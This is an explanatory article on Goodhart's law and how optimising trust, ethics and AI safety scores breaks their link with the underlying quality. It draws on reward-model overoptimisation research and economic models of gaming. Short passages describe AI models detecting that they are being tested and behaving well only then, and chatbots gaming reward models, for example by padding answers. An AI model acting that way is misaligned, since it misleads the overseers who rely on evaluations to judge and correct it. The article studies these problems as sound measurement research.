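# Goodhart's law and scores for trustworthiness and ethics

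## What a trust or ethics score measures

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people base decisions on it. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark in 1975, about monetary policy. Writers have since applied it to schools, hospitals and universities, and to scores that rate people, companies or AI models for trustworthiness, safety or ethics. Nobody can observe those qualities directly, so anyone scoring them has to measure something else, such as customers' ratings, a company's published policies or a model's answers to test questions. Other people then use the score to decide what to buy, where to invest or how to train models, and it can rise while the quality it is meant to measure stays the same.

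Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched a score of this sort, the Safety Index, on 1 December 2026. According to its launch article, *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines five evaluations. Four build on the public tests FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. Artificial Analysis developed the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to test whether a model keeps refusing when a user tries common tricks to get round its safeguards.

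The score includes harmless requests because, as Artificial Analysis points out, a model that refused everything would come top if only refusals counted, even though it would be useless. Some public tests already guard against this. Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs each of more than a thousand expert-written harmful prompts with a benign one, and a model that refuses the benign prompt gets a worse mark for over-refusal. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* has one set of prompts that sound sensitive but deserve an answer and another set that a model should refuse.

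Artificial Analysis combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers, using a mean that gives more weight to refusal. The score of a model that refuses everything depends on the type of mean and the weights. With a hypothetical weight of two thirds on refusal, an ordinary weighted average would give that model 67 out of 100, the same as a model that answers every harmless request and half of the harmful ones. A harmonic mean, which falls to zero when either rate does, would give it zero. Both methods are defensible, but choosing between them involves a judgement about how much caution should count, which readers can't see from the final score.

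Artificial Analysis drew up a list of risks with NVIDIA, Microsoft and other partners, but the first version of the index covers only the harms on it that nearly everyone condemns, such as cyberattacks, child abuse, self-harm and weapons of mass destruction. Artificial Analysis left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because it considers the correct response to them a matter of judgement, and data privacy because it thinks too much depends on context. It deferred deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) to a later version, so the first version does not lower a model's score for lying to users.

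Gray Swan, an AI safety startup that supported the same list of risks, launched its own tracker on the same day. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that this tracker does cover ideological bias, as well as "dark patterns", which are manipulative design tricks.

### Construct, proxy and target

A score's construct is the quality its makers want to measure. The construct of the Safety Index is safety according to its name, but something like well-judged refusal according to its description. A proxy is the observable quantity used in place of the construct, here the refusals and answers that models give in the five evaluations. A proxy can itself be measured by another proxy. The Stanford release of OR-Bench detects refusals by looking for typical refusal phrases, so the phrases stand in for refusal, which stands in for safety. A model that apologised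 at length and then complied might well be counted as refusing.

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its construct. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, takes the standard tests of it from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental traits, and applies them to AI benchmarks:

- Content validity is a matter of coverage: whether the items sample the whole construct or only the part that is easy to score. The Safety Index has good content validity for refusing to help with weapons and, as yet, none for honesty.
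- Criterion validity is a matter of agreement with something outside the test, above all with what happens later in real use.
- Convergent and discriminant evidence comes from comparing scores with one another. A safety score should go up and down with other measures of safety, and it should not simply follow something unrelated. If a safety ranking turned out to be a ranking of general ability under another name, that would count against it.

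A score can fail these tests before anyone has tried to manipulate it. Caban cites a review of ten popular benchmarks for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks. Like the all-refusing model, these agents got credit for doing nothing. Agreement among graders doesn't help much, because several judges can give identical marks to the same distorted material. Caban argues that their agreement then shows only that they all saw the same distortion.

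A proxy becomes a target when rewards, penalties, selection or training depend on it, even if nobody announces it as one. Artificial Analysis wants its index to help people choose models, and if buyers do choose by it, developers have a commercial reason to raise their scores. Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, hopes that his tracker will set off a "race to the top". Whether it does depends on whether developers raise their scores by improving their models' behaviour or by gaming, which means raising a score without a matching change in behaviour. Gaming in this sense needs no intent to deceive, because a training process that optimises for a score will find the easiest ways to raise it on its own.

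### Trust and trustworthiness

Many scores mix up trust and trustworthiness, as people also do in everyday speech. Trust is the reliance that people place in a person, an organisation or a system. Trustworthiness is the quality that makes such reliance warranted, whether or not anyone places it.

A survey can measure trust accurately and still rank people in the wrong order for trustworthiness. For example, a swindler who runs an investment club might remember the names of his clients' children and pay early investors on time with later investors' deposits. His clients would trust him completely until the money ran out. A stranger who has just moved to the same town might be honest enough to return a lost wallet with all the cash in it, but nobody trusts her yet because she has no references and an abrupt manner. A survey of the townspeople would rank the swindler above her. Better wording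 or a larger sample wouldn't fix the ranking, because the townspeople don't know about his fraud or her honesty.

*Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and found that writers use "trustworthiness" to mean either an objective attribute of the trusted party or the perception of that party by the people who trust it. In the perception sense, a swindler is trustworthy as long as his clients trust him, and a poll of those clients can't be wrong about it. Only the objective sense allows a trust score to be wrong, so it is the useful one for asking how far a score differs from actual trustworthiness.

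People's trust in an AI system doesn't always match its trustworthiness. Mehrotra and colleagues mention a study in which people without legal training used ChatGPT for legal information and often trusted it more than its answers deserved. If those users had rated their satisfaction, their excess trust would have raised ChatGPT's score.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

People who worry about targeted scores usually cite Goodhart, but at least three different claims go under his name. His own was narrow and concerned monetary policy. *Goodhart's law* (2018) gives a detailed account of its origin in Goodhart's first person, but a central-banking blog reposted the text without giving its source, so it calls for some caution. In the early 1970s, central banks wanted an intermediate target to help them control inflation. Each picked the measure of the money supply that had so far shown the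 steadiest relationship with nominal incomes. By 1975, many such relationships had broken down. The oil shock and other upheavals could explain part of that, but the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The bank's bibliography marks his paper as the first reference to the law. The reposted account describes the remark as a humorous aside based on limited observation, and Goodhart said much the same in an interview for the book *Tickbox*. Radix UK's *Big data*, an article by the book's author, quotes him complaining mildly that he is better known for a throwaway line than for his academic articles. The remark's origins are a reason not to treat the "law" like a law of physics.

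The American psychologist Donald Campbell described the same problem at about the same time as Goodhart, probably a little earlier. He presented a version of his paper *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976) at a conference in Hungary in May 1974. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, treats the two discoveries as independent and puts Campbell first. Campbell's law is that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more "subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". His example was school tests. When scores become the goal of teaching, they stop being good evidence of what pupils know, and the teaching gets worse.

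The second half of Campbell's sentence goes beyond Goodhart's. A story from colonial Hanoi, retold in a University of Bonn (2023) interview about research on failing proxies, illustrates both halves. The French government paid a reward for every rat tail, as proof that the catcher had removed a rat from the sewers. Soon people saw live rats without tails, presumably spared so that they could breed, and some residents set up rat farms. The count of tails no longer tracked the number of dead rats, which is roughly Goodhart's point. The city was also now paying people to produce rats, which illustrates Campbell's further point.

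Most people know the law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The sentence comes from *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), a paper on British universities which argues more broadly that auditing endangers the work it inspects. Strathern was following the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, and a University of Cambridge page on the law credits her with a shorter and more general version. Her version is also much stronger. Goodhart's "tend to" allows exceptions, and Campbell's "the more" makes the damage a matter of degree. Taken literally, Strathern's sentence means that a targeted score cannot keep tracking its construct well enough to be useful. Goodhart's and Campbell's wordings leave that possibility open, to be settled by evidence.

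In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) say that people have applied the law so broadly that its meaning may have become ambiguous. They distinguish four mechanisms that can cause the failure the law describes.

### Why ethical qualities are hard to measure

Scores for ethical qualities can rarely be checked against a later outcome. Goodhart's central bankers had separate statistics on inflation, so they could see when their chosen measure of money stopped predicting it. A lender who relies on a credit score eventually learns who repaid. But if a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, nobody learns whether the person asking would have made one. Similarly, an official who never took a bribe has the same clean record as one who took bribes and wasn't caught. Criterion validity, the agreement between a score and an outside result, is therefore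 close to untestable for ethical qualities, and a score can become a much worse measure of its construct before anyone notices.

Much of what people mean by trustworthiness is that someone behaves the same way whether or not they are observed. An evaluator can measure only observed conduct and has to infer the rest. That inference is safe for a bridge or a thermometer, since neither behaves differently under inspection, but it may not be safe for a person, a company or a sufficiently capable AI model.

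Motives are also hidden, and they matter for predicting behavior as well as for deciding who deserves praise. If one shopkeeper gives correct change because he is honest and another does so only because an inspector visits every Friday, a score based on years of correct change would rate them equally. Once the inspections stop, the second shopkeeper loses his reason to give correct change, and the score would be wrong about him.

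Finally, people disagree about what a trust or ethics score should measure. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) gives examples for AI safety, which may mean patient privacy and accurate diagnosis in healthcare and age-appropriate content in education. The European Union has a binding law on AI, while American federal policy has relied on voluntary compliance. Expectations also change as models become capable of more serious harm. Mehrotra and colleagues go further, calling trustworthiness a contested concept shaped by those with the power to define it.

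Given such disagreement, a test-maker can impose an answer or test only the uncontroversial parts. Artificial Analysis did the second and said so openly. Across the field, though, the result is uneven coverage. Caban cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the European Union's list of relevant model capabilities. Of the coverage that mattered for regulation, 61.6% went to the tendency to make things up and 31.2% to reliable performance. None went to evading human oversight, which is arguably the nearest thing in an AI model to misconduct behind an employer's back.

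### Opinions, disclosures and tests

No one can measure trustworthiness or ethics directly, so nearly all scores use one or more of three proxies: what people think of the subject, what the subject reveals about itself, or how it behaves in a test.

Opinions include star ratings, surveys and the thumbs-up button under a chatbot's reply. They are easy to collect and draw on experience that no inspector has, such as whether the parcel arrived. But they measure trust, which is only as reliable as the people who give it. The subject can please those people without deserving their confidence, as the swindler did, or pay them for good reviews. When customers cannot judge what matters, such as whether legal advice was correct, they will rate what they can judge, perhaps the tone and the speed.

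Disclosures are the policies, reports and figures that an organisation publishes or hands over. Scores of companies rely heavily on them because outsiders can rarely watch a company at work. In Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for example, an independent panel of experts grades AI developers on evidence gathered for a set of chosen indicators. It grades companies, unlike Artificial Analysis' similarly named index, which counts what models do. Experts can weigh context, which a formula cannot. But a company selects the evidence it supplies, and writing a good policy is easier than following it. Missing disclosures are also hard to grade, because a firm that publishes nothing about its failures may have had none or may have chosen not to report them.

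Tests come closest to measuring conduct, because the tester sets up a situation and records what the subject does. But the situation is artificial, and subjects eventually become familiar with it. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* grades chatbots on their responses to hazardous prompts. MLCommons acknowledges that the benchmark tests only the hazards listed in its standard and uses single invented prompts instead of long conversations with real malicious or vulnerable users. A good grade means that a system appears about as risky as a reference group of current models, or less risky, and MLCommons states that it does not mean the system is risk-free.

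Developers can also train a model on test questions or close variants of them, so Scale AI keeps some of its FORTRESS prompts private. Private prompts don't help if the model can detect from their style that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it could let a model behave well only during tests. Some models do change their behaviour when they detect a test, which *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* lists among the newer problems in designing evaluations.

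In practice, the proxies overlap. Most public data on model safety comes from developers' own testing, as iAfrica notes in its report on Gray Swan's tracker. If a developer runs ten tests and publishes only the four best results, those results measure behaviour but also depend on what the developer chose to disclose, so they have the weaknesses of both proxies.

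## How optimising a score breaks its link with the quality

A score can be a fair measure of trustworthiness until someone starts pushing it upwards. An employer does this by hiring only the top scorers, a developer by training a model towards the score, and the people being scored by trying to raise their own marks. Optimisation pressure is how hard they push. Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways this pressure can break the link between a score and the quality it is meant to measure: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Regressional and extremal failures can arise just from selecting high scorers. Causal failures happen when someone intervenes to raise the score, and adversarial ones when the scored party has aims of its own. Real cases often involve more than one type.

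### Regressional: the top scorer is also lucky

Suppose a supermarket chain gives 1,000 applicants for a cashier's job an integrity questionnaire and hires the one with the highest score. Each score S is the sum of the applicant's true honesty T and an error E from things like mood and misread questions. Let T and E be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. None of the applicants lie on the questionnaire or have been coached.

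The scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score is on average about 4.58. Honesty and error contribute equally to the variance in scores, so on average each also contributes half of the best score, or about 2.29. If the chain could measure honesty without error, the applicant it chose would have an expected honesty of 3.24 instead of 2.29.

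| Applicants | Expected best score | Expected honesty of the best scorer | Expected honesty if the chain could choose on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule. The expected quality of a person with a given score is the average quality plus a fraction of the difference between their score and the average score. That fraction is Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E)), which here is one half.

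As the pool grows, the best score overstates the winner's honesty by more, but the winner's honesty also rises with each row of the table. If this overstatement were the only problem, choosing more strictly would always improve honesty, though by less than it raised the score.

Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure avoids the regressional effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of rational agents, calls it the easiest kind to deal with, because Bayes' rule can correct for it. These claims are compatible. The chain can halve every applicant's lead to get an unbiased forecast of how its new cashier will behave, but this doesn't change the applicants' order, so it still hires the same person. It needs a better measure to hire someone more honest. For example, averaging two questionnaires with independent errors would raise the winner's expected honesty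 from 2.29 to about 2.65.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the result of optimising a measure depends on the tail of its error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. They call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal and strong when it does harm, which is more likely when the tail is long.

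A variation on the cashier example shows how that can happen. Say the questionnaire now measures honesty perfectly, except that a software fault adds 10 points to the score of one applicant in 500. In a pool of 10, the fault rarely appears, and the top scorer's expected honesty is about 1.5. With 100 applicants it is about 2.1. With 1,000 it drops to about 0.9, because in 86% of such pools at least one faulty score is present and takes first place. The chain searched harder and got a less honest cashier. (With a far larger pool the figure would climb again, since the chain would be picking the most honest of many applicants with faulty scores. Errors with a truly long tail allow no such recovery.)

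### Extremal: the score leaves the range where it worked

Suppose a test-maker notices that, among today's chatbots, those that say "I'm not sure" more often also mislead people less. A developer then trains a chatbot to say it as often as possible, and the chatbot says it even when asked whether Paris is in France. The original observation was correct, but it came from chatbots that hedged only a little or a moderate amount.

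Suppose a chatbot's score, x, is the amount it hedges, and its honesty is 2x − x². If existing chatbots all score between 0 and 0.5, honesty rises from 0 to 0.75 over that range, and a straight line fits fairly well. Honesty peaks at x = 1 and falls back to zero at x = 2, which is four times the highest score the test-maker had seen.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions of this. In one, the same relationship holds everywhere, but the early data covered too narrow a range to reveal its shape, as with the curve above. In the other, the relationship itself changes past some point. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Something similar might happen with hedging if users stopped paying attention to warnings that came with every answer. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional failure to interpolation and extremal failure to extrapolation,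 and says the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply.

#### Over-optimisation in AI training

Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall in language models. Developers often train chatbots using a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Its score is a proxy for what people want. Checking that score against real people takes many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its choices as correct. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons.

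They then optimised models from the GPT-3 series against the small reward models in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the one the reward model scores highest is kept. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model itself so that it produces higher-scoring answers. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the score from the small reward model mostly kept rising.

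Simple formulas fitted the gold curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised model's answers have moved from those of the original. The gold score was then

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α describes the early gains and β the later damage. It follows from the best-of-n formula that the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and then tested it up to n = 60,000, so it made a real prediction.

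Their rule for normal errors says that quality keeps rising with the score, so it can't explain a fall in quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure, because optimisation produces answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. Larger reward models and more comparison data reduced the fall, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Optimising a larger chatbot did not make the fall worse, but they tried only two sizes. Penalising the chatbot for moving away from its starting point worked no better than stopping early, though they suspect this result depends on training settings.

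The experiment is useful history, but it leaves out much of what matters for a trust score. The gold model imitated human judgement, so the curves don't show the gap between what raters prefer and what is good for them. The GPT-3 models are also several generations old. Gao and colleagues thought them too weak to manipulate the reward model on purpose, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

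#### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the fall with geometry. Suppose a developer has 10 units of training effort to divide between a chatbot's accuracy, x, and its friendly tone, y. The chatbot's trustworthiness is 2x + y, but its score is x + 2y. Starting from zero, the score rises fastest when tone increases twice as fast as accuracy. Trustworthiness also rises until the effort runs out at x = 3.3 and y = 6.7, where the score is 16.7 and trustworthiness is 13.3.

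The developer can now raise the score only by trading accuracy for tone. If training continues until all 10 units go into tone, the score reaches 20 and trustworthiness drops to 10.

Karwowski and colleagues show that the general case has the same structure. They describe each possible way for an AI agent to behave by how often it takes each action in each situation. Together, these descriptions form a solid with flat faces, and the score and the true goal are directions in the space around it. If the angle between the directions is less than 90 degrees, moving towards a higher score at first serves the true goal too. When the agent's behaviour reaches a face of the solid, it has to move along that face, which may lead away from the true goal. This is more likely with a wider angle or further optimisation.

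In experiments on small artificial worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross, true performance rose and then fell 19.3% of the time as the agent optimised an imperfect score. The percentage depends on the choice of worlds, but it counts against a literal reading of Strathern's "ceases to be a good measure", because in about four fifths of cases pushing the score as far as it would go did not produce the fall.

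Karwowski and colleagues also propose a rule for when to stop optimising. The developer should stop once the score's gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times the steepest possible gain, where θ is the largest plausible angle between the score and the true goal. In the chatbot example the angle is about 37 degrees, so the threshold is 60% of the steepest gain. The score rises at the full rate until the effort runs out, then at only 32% of that rate. A developer following the rule therefore stops at a trustworthiness of 13.3 and misses the best result, 20, which requires putting all the effort into accuracy.

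In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall, but stopping early also lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the kind of world. The rule is pessimistic, stopping as soon as performance on any goal within the angle θ would start to fall, even if performance on the real goal would have kept improving. It also requires knowing θ. For a trust score, this means comparing the score with expensive expert judgements of trustworthiness, and if the estimate of θ is too small, the true reward can still fall.

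### Causal: raising a sign of the quality

Hospital wards where staff feel safe admitting mistakes might well file more error reports. If so, an inspector could reasonably use the number of reports as a sign of candour. Suppose management, wanting more candour, then sets every ward a quota of twenty reports a month, and nurses meet it by reporting trivial problems such as missing pens. The number of reports rises, but staff are no more candid than before, because the quota does nothing about the fear of blame that kept them quiet.

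The count was useful for choosing a ward but not for changing one. Causal failure can happen even when someone has understood the past correctly. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a planner with a correct model of wind speeds builds so many windmills that they slow the wind.

They describe three points at which someone can intervene, and each has an equivalent on the wards:

- Someone can set the score directly. A ward manager might write the missing reports herself at the end of the month.
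- Someone can change a step between the quality and the score. A new form that takes one minute instead of ten would bring in more reports from nurses who are no more candid than before.
- Someone can change a common cause of both. Extra staff might give nurses time to talk about mistakes as well as to report them. Candour would then really improve, but if every ward now had enough staff, the remaining differences in the number of reports would reveal less about which wards were candid.

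The extra staff improve the hospital but make the score a worse measure of its quality. Manheim and Garrabrant make the same point about a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills. The pupils' results on two different tests may go up while the correlation between those results weakens.

*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) reports that at least 22 American states used software that graded essays mainly on features such as sentence length, vocabulary, spelling and grammar. These features tend to accompany good writing but don't make an essay good, and computer-generated gibberish with plenty of sophisticated words also got high marks. Gao and colleagues describe how a reward model could fail in the same way. If informative answers tend to be long, the reward model may learn to reward length, and the chatbot will write longer answers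 that are no more informative. An automatic grader of moral reasoning could fail this way too. Thoughtful answers may often mention the people affected and the objections to a plan, and a model can learn to mention them without weighing them.

### Adversarial: people act on the score

People usually know when a score affects their pay or reputation, and they may try to raise it in ways its designers didn't intend. Thomas and Uminsky describe a scandal at the American bank Wells Fargo, which used cross-selling (getting existing customers to open more accounts) to measure long-term customer relationships. Under intense pressure to increase cross-selling, employees opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts without customers' consent.

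Manheim and Garrabrant would class this as a "cobra effect", after a story much like that of Hanoi's rat farms, about a bounty on cobras in colonial India. The reward changes what people want, and they find a way to earn it that its designer had not considered. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a version without a reward, which they name after Campbell. For example, a fraudster might open fifty accounts on a marketplace, wait to see which ones get good trust scores, and use only those. When the marketplace promotes its high scorers, it promotes the fraudster's accounts too.

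#### How stakes change what a score measures

In *Muddled Information* (2019), the economists Frankel and Kartik model people who differ in two traits. The "natural action" is what a person would do if nobody were judging, and "gaming ability" is how easily the person can do more than that to raise their score. As the incentive to score highly grows, scores reveal more about gaming ability and less about natural actions.

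A simplified version takes only a few lines of algebra. Credit scores are a good example, since they rate how far a lender can trust a borrower. Let q be a borrower's natural reliability and g her gaming ability. She can add a points to her score, perhaps by opening and closing accounts at the right moments. Each added point is worth s to her, where s stands for the stakes, and the total cost of adding a points is a²/(2g). She therefore chooses a to maximise

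sa − a²/(2g)

She gains s and loses a/g by adding one more point, so she stops when a/g = s, which gives a = sg. Her score is then q + sg.

If reliability and gaming ability vary independently among borrowers, each with a variance of 1, the scores have a variance of 1 + s², where s is the stakes. Reliability accounts for 1/(1 + s²) of that variance. Its share falls from 0.8 at stakes of 0.5 to 0.5 at stakes of 1 and 0.2 at stakes of 2, where a score mostly reflects how good the borrower is at managing credit scores.

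Higher stakes can also reverse the order of individual borrowers. At stakes of 0.25, a reliable borrower with q = 2 and g = 1 scores 2.25, and a less reliable one with q = 1 and g = 3 scores 1.75. At stakes of 1, they score 3 and 4, so the less reliable borrower ranks higher.

This damage comes from differences in gaming ability. If everyone were equally good at gaming the score, all scores would go up by the same amount and the ranking would stay the same. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2021) mentions another harmless case, from standard signalling theory, in which raising the score is easier for people who have more of the quality. High scores can then still identify the people who have more of it, even though everyone is trying to score highly.

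For ethical qualities the opposite seems more likely. In slides for the 2021 paper, Frankel and Kartik (2020) list willingness to cheat as one thing gaming ability can represent, and honest people are presumably less willing to cheat. The table shows how much of the variation in scores honesty explains when honesty and gaming ability are independent, and when they have a hypothetical correlation of −0.5.

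| Stakes s | Honesty and gaming ability independent | Correlation of −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0 |

With the negative correlation, the score carries no information about honesty at stakes of 2. At higher stakes, people with higher scores are less honest on average. How closely any real ethics score matches this pattern depends on a correlation that is hard to measure.

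The simplified version exaggerates the damage in one respect, because it fixes the value of a point. In Frankel and Kartik's 2019 model, people benefit from what others infer about them, and sensible lenders trust a score less when they expect gaming. If the traits are again independent, the stakes are 2 and lenders give each point half its face value, a point is worth only 1 to the borrower. Reliability then accounts for half of the variance, which justifies the lenders' discount. The stakes would have to be 10 to bring that share down to 0.2. Discounting therefore slows the loss of information without reversing it, and a designer who commits to giving the score still less weight can slow it further.

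#### Effort moves to what the score counts

Some targets do damage even when nobody cheats. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Incentive pay makes people work harder, but it also affects how they divide their attention between tasks. In the paper's main model, the burden on the worker depends on total effort across all tasks, so better pay for one task draws effort away from the others.

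A financial adviser, for example, owes her clients at least two kinds of honesty: giving each of them the leaflet about risks, and telling them when a product is wrong for them. Her employer can count leaflets but can't listen to every conversation. If it pays a bonus for leaflets, she has a reason to spend her time on them and keep the conversations short. Her clients may then get worse service, even though she really does hand out more leaflets.

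Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract can be a fixed wage that ignores measured performance. More generally, the case for rewarding one activity gets weaker as the activities that compete with it become harder to measure. They introduce this with a dispute about paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which opponents feared would harm curiosity and creative thinking. A fixed wage, however, works only if people will do a reasonable amount of the job without a bonus.

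They also suggest dividing the work, so that one person does the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another does the rest. That could work for a production worker who might otherwise neglect her machines, because someone else can maintain them. It is less promising for ethics, because the adviser has to be honest in her own conversations even if her employer hires somebody else to hand out leaflets.

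### Telling improvement from gaming

Effort to raise a score can also improve the quality it is meant to measure. A borrower can raise her credit score by juggling accounts, which is gaming, or by starting to pay her bills on time, which is improvement. Frankel and Kartik assume in their 2021 paper that all such effort is gaming. They contrast this with Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2019 work on classification algorithms, in which effort can also produce something the designer wants.

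The credit-score model can include both gaming and real improvement. Suppose borrowers can also raise their actual reliability by i points at a cost of i²/(2h), where h is the ease of improving. By the same reasoning as before, they choose i = sh. If the stakes s are 1, h is 0.5 for everyone and gaming ability averages 1, reliability rises by 0.5 points and gaming adds another point on average, so the average score rises by 1.5 points.

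Making the score a target has made borrowers more reliable, but the score is now worse at telling them apart. Reliability still accounts for only half of the variance in scores, as it did at stakes of 1 without any improvement. This may please a regulator who wants more bills paid on time, but it makes it harder for a lender to choose between two applicants. Frankel and Kartik note in their slides that the designer should reward the score more strongly if the effort to raise it is productive than if it is pure gaming.

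Finding out how much of the 1.5 rise is improvement requires a held-out measure, which is a measure of the same quality that carries no rewards. An unbiased measure of reliability that borrowers had no reason to manipulate would rise by 0.5, and comparing the two figures would show that a third of the score's rise was real improvement. The gold model in Gao and colleagues' experiment was a held-out measure. It showed the fall because the chatbots were optimising for a different reward model.

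Thomas and Uminsky describe how some English hospitals responded to a target for waiting times in emergency departments. The hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to free up staff, kept patients waiting in ambulances, and put stretchers in hallways and called them beds. According to official figures, 90% of patients were seen in less than four hours, but in a survey of patients, only 69% said they had waited less than that. Some of the gap might come from faulty memories or from patients counting from an earlier point than the hospital did, so it isn't a precise estimate of gaming, but it does suggest that the official figure overstated how many patients were seen within four hours.

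A held-out measure can have its own faults. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, studied AI systems that answer questions and point to the sentences that support each answer. A public leaderboard scored the systems by comparing their answers and chosen sentences with reference versions. When people rated ten of the systems, the automatic scores correlated poorly with their ratings. The scores also became less informative the more often researchers used them, as Goodhart's law would suggest, though Schuff and colleagues call their evidence initial.

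Human ratings used to check an automatic score may measure trust instead of trustworthiness. Schuff and colleagues cite an experiment in which users trusted one of two decision-support systems more and rated it as more helpful, although they performed significantly better with the other. If ratings like these were the held-out measure, a system that had only become more persuasive would appear to have improved.

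The held-out measure also shouldn't be open to the same tricks as the target. If a developer trains a model to recognise the style of one safety test, a second test in the same style will give the same false result. Once people learn that the second measure affects decisions, they have a reason to game it too.

A gap between the target score and a good held-out measure isn't always caused by gaming. If the supermarket's winning applicant took a second questionnaire with fresh errors, her expected score would be 2.29, half of what she got the first time, because her first score was lucky, although she never cheated. Comparing whole groups instead of winners helps, since luck largely cancels out over 1,000 applicants. If the average score on the target climbs from year to year while the average on the held-out measure stays flat, gaming becomes a much better explanation, provided the held-out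 measure covers the part of the quality that people worked on. A patient survey about waiting times alone would miss any improvement in how honestly doctors spoke to patients.

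## Scores built from users' trust: seller ratings and approval of chatbots

*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) describes how one large online labour market rates workers. When a job ends, the platform asks the employer to give the worker up to five stars on each of six criteria. Skills and quality of work each make up 20% of the rating, and availability, punctuality, communication and cooperation each make up 15%. The platform averages a worker's ratings, giving more weight to jobs that paid more, and shows the result on the worker's profile.

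A worker's rating depends on what past employers noticed and were willing to say, and new employers use it to decide whom to hire. A worker or seller can game a rating by buying favourable reviews, by pleasing or pressuring the people who give them, or by abandoning a bad record and starting again under a new name.

### Bought reviews

Sellers on Amazon buy reviews in private Facebook groups. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, found about 23 such groups on an average day in 2020, with around 16,000 members each. A seller posts a picture of a product, and a willing customer buys it at full price, waits about ten days, posts a five-star review and gets the money back through PayPal. For about 15% of products, the seller added a commission, on average $6.24. Amazon labels the review a "Verified Purchase" because the reviewer did buy the product, even if they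 haven't opened it.

A fake review pays off sooner for a worse product. In He and colleagues' example, two products both sell for $25, but the worse one costs $15 to make and the better one costs $20. For each fake review, the seller gives away one product and loses about $4.37 to sales tax, PayPal and Amazon's commission, for a total of $19.37 on the worse product and $24.37 on the better one. A genuine sale earns $8 on the worse product and $3 on the better one, so the seller recovers the cost of the review after 2.4 extra sales of the worse product or 8.1 of the better one. This is the harmful pattern in Frankel and Kartik's model, where those with less of the quality being scored find it easier to raise their score.

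From October 2019 to June 2020, research assistants picked about 1,500 products roughly at random from the groups' posts, and He and colleagues tracked each product's reviews and sales rank on Amazon. After the recruiting began, the average rating in new reviews rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, then fell back within two to four weeks. The number of new reviews each week nearly doubled, and sales rose from about 16 units a week to about 20. After the recruiting stopped, sales dropped and ratings ended up lower than before it began.

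Many sellers also cut prices or bought advertising during these campaigns, so the rise in sales could have had other causes. Amazon unintentionally created a comparison in mid-March 2020, when it deleted far more reviews than usual. The 74 products whose sellers started recruiting around then gained few or no reviews from it. He and colleagues compared them with 1,307 products whose sellers had started at other times. Fake reviews lowered the logarithm of sales rank by 0.375, enough to move a product from 10,000th place to about 6,900th. That is a reduction of about 31%; He and colleagues report 45.5%, which is the percentage increase for the reverse move. The comparison group of 74 products is small, but the version published in 2022 still describes the effect on sales as large and causal.

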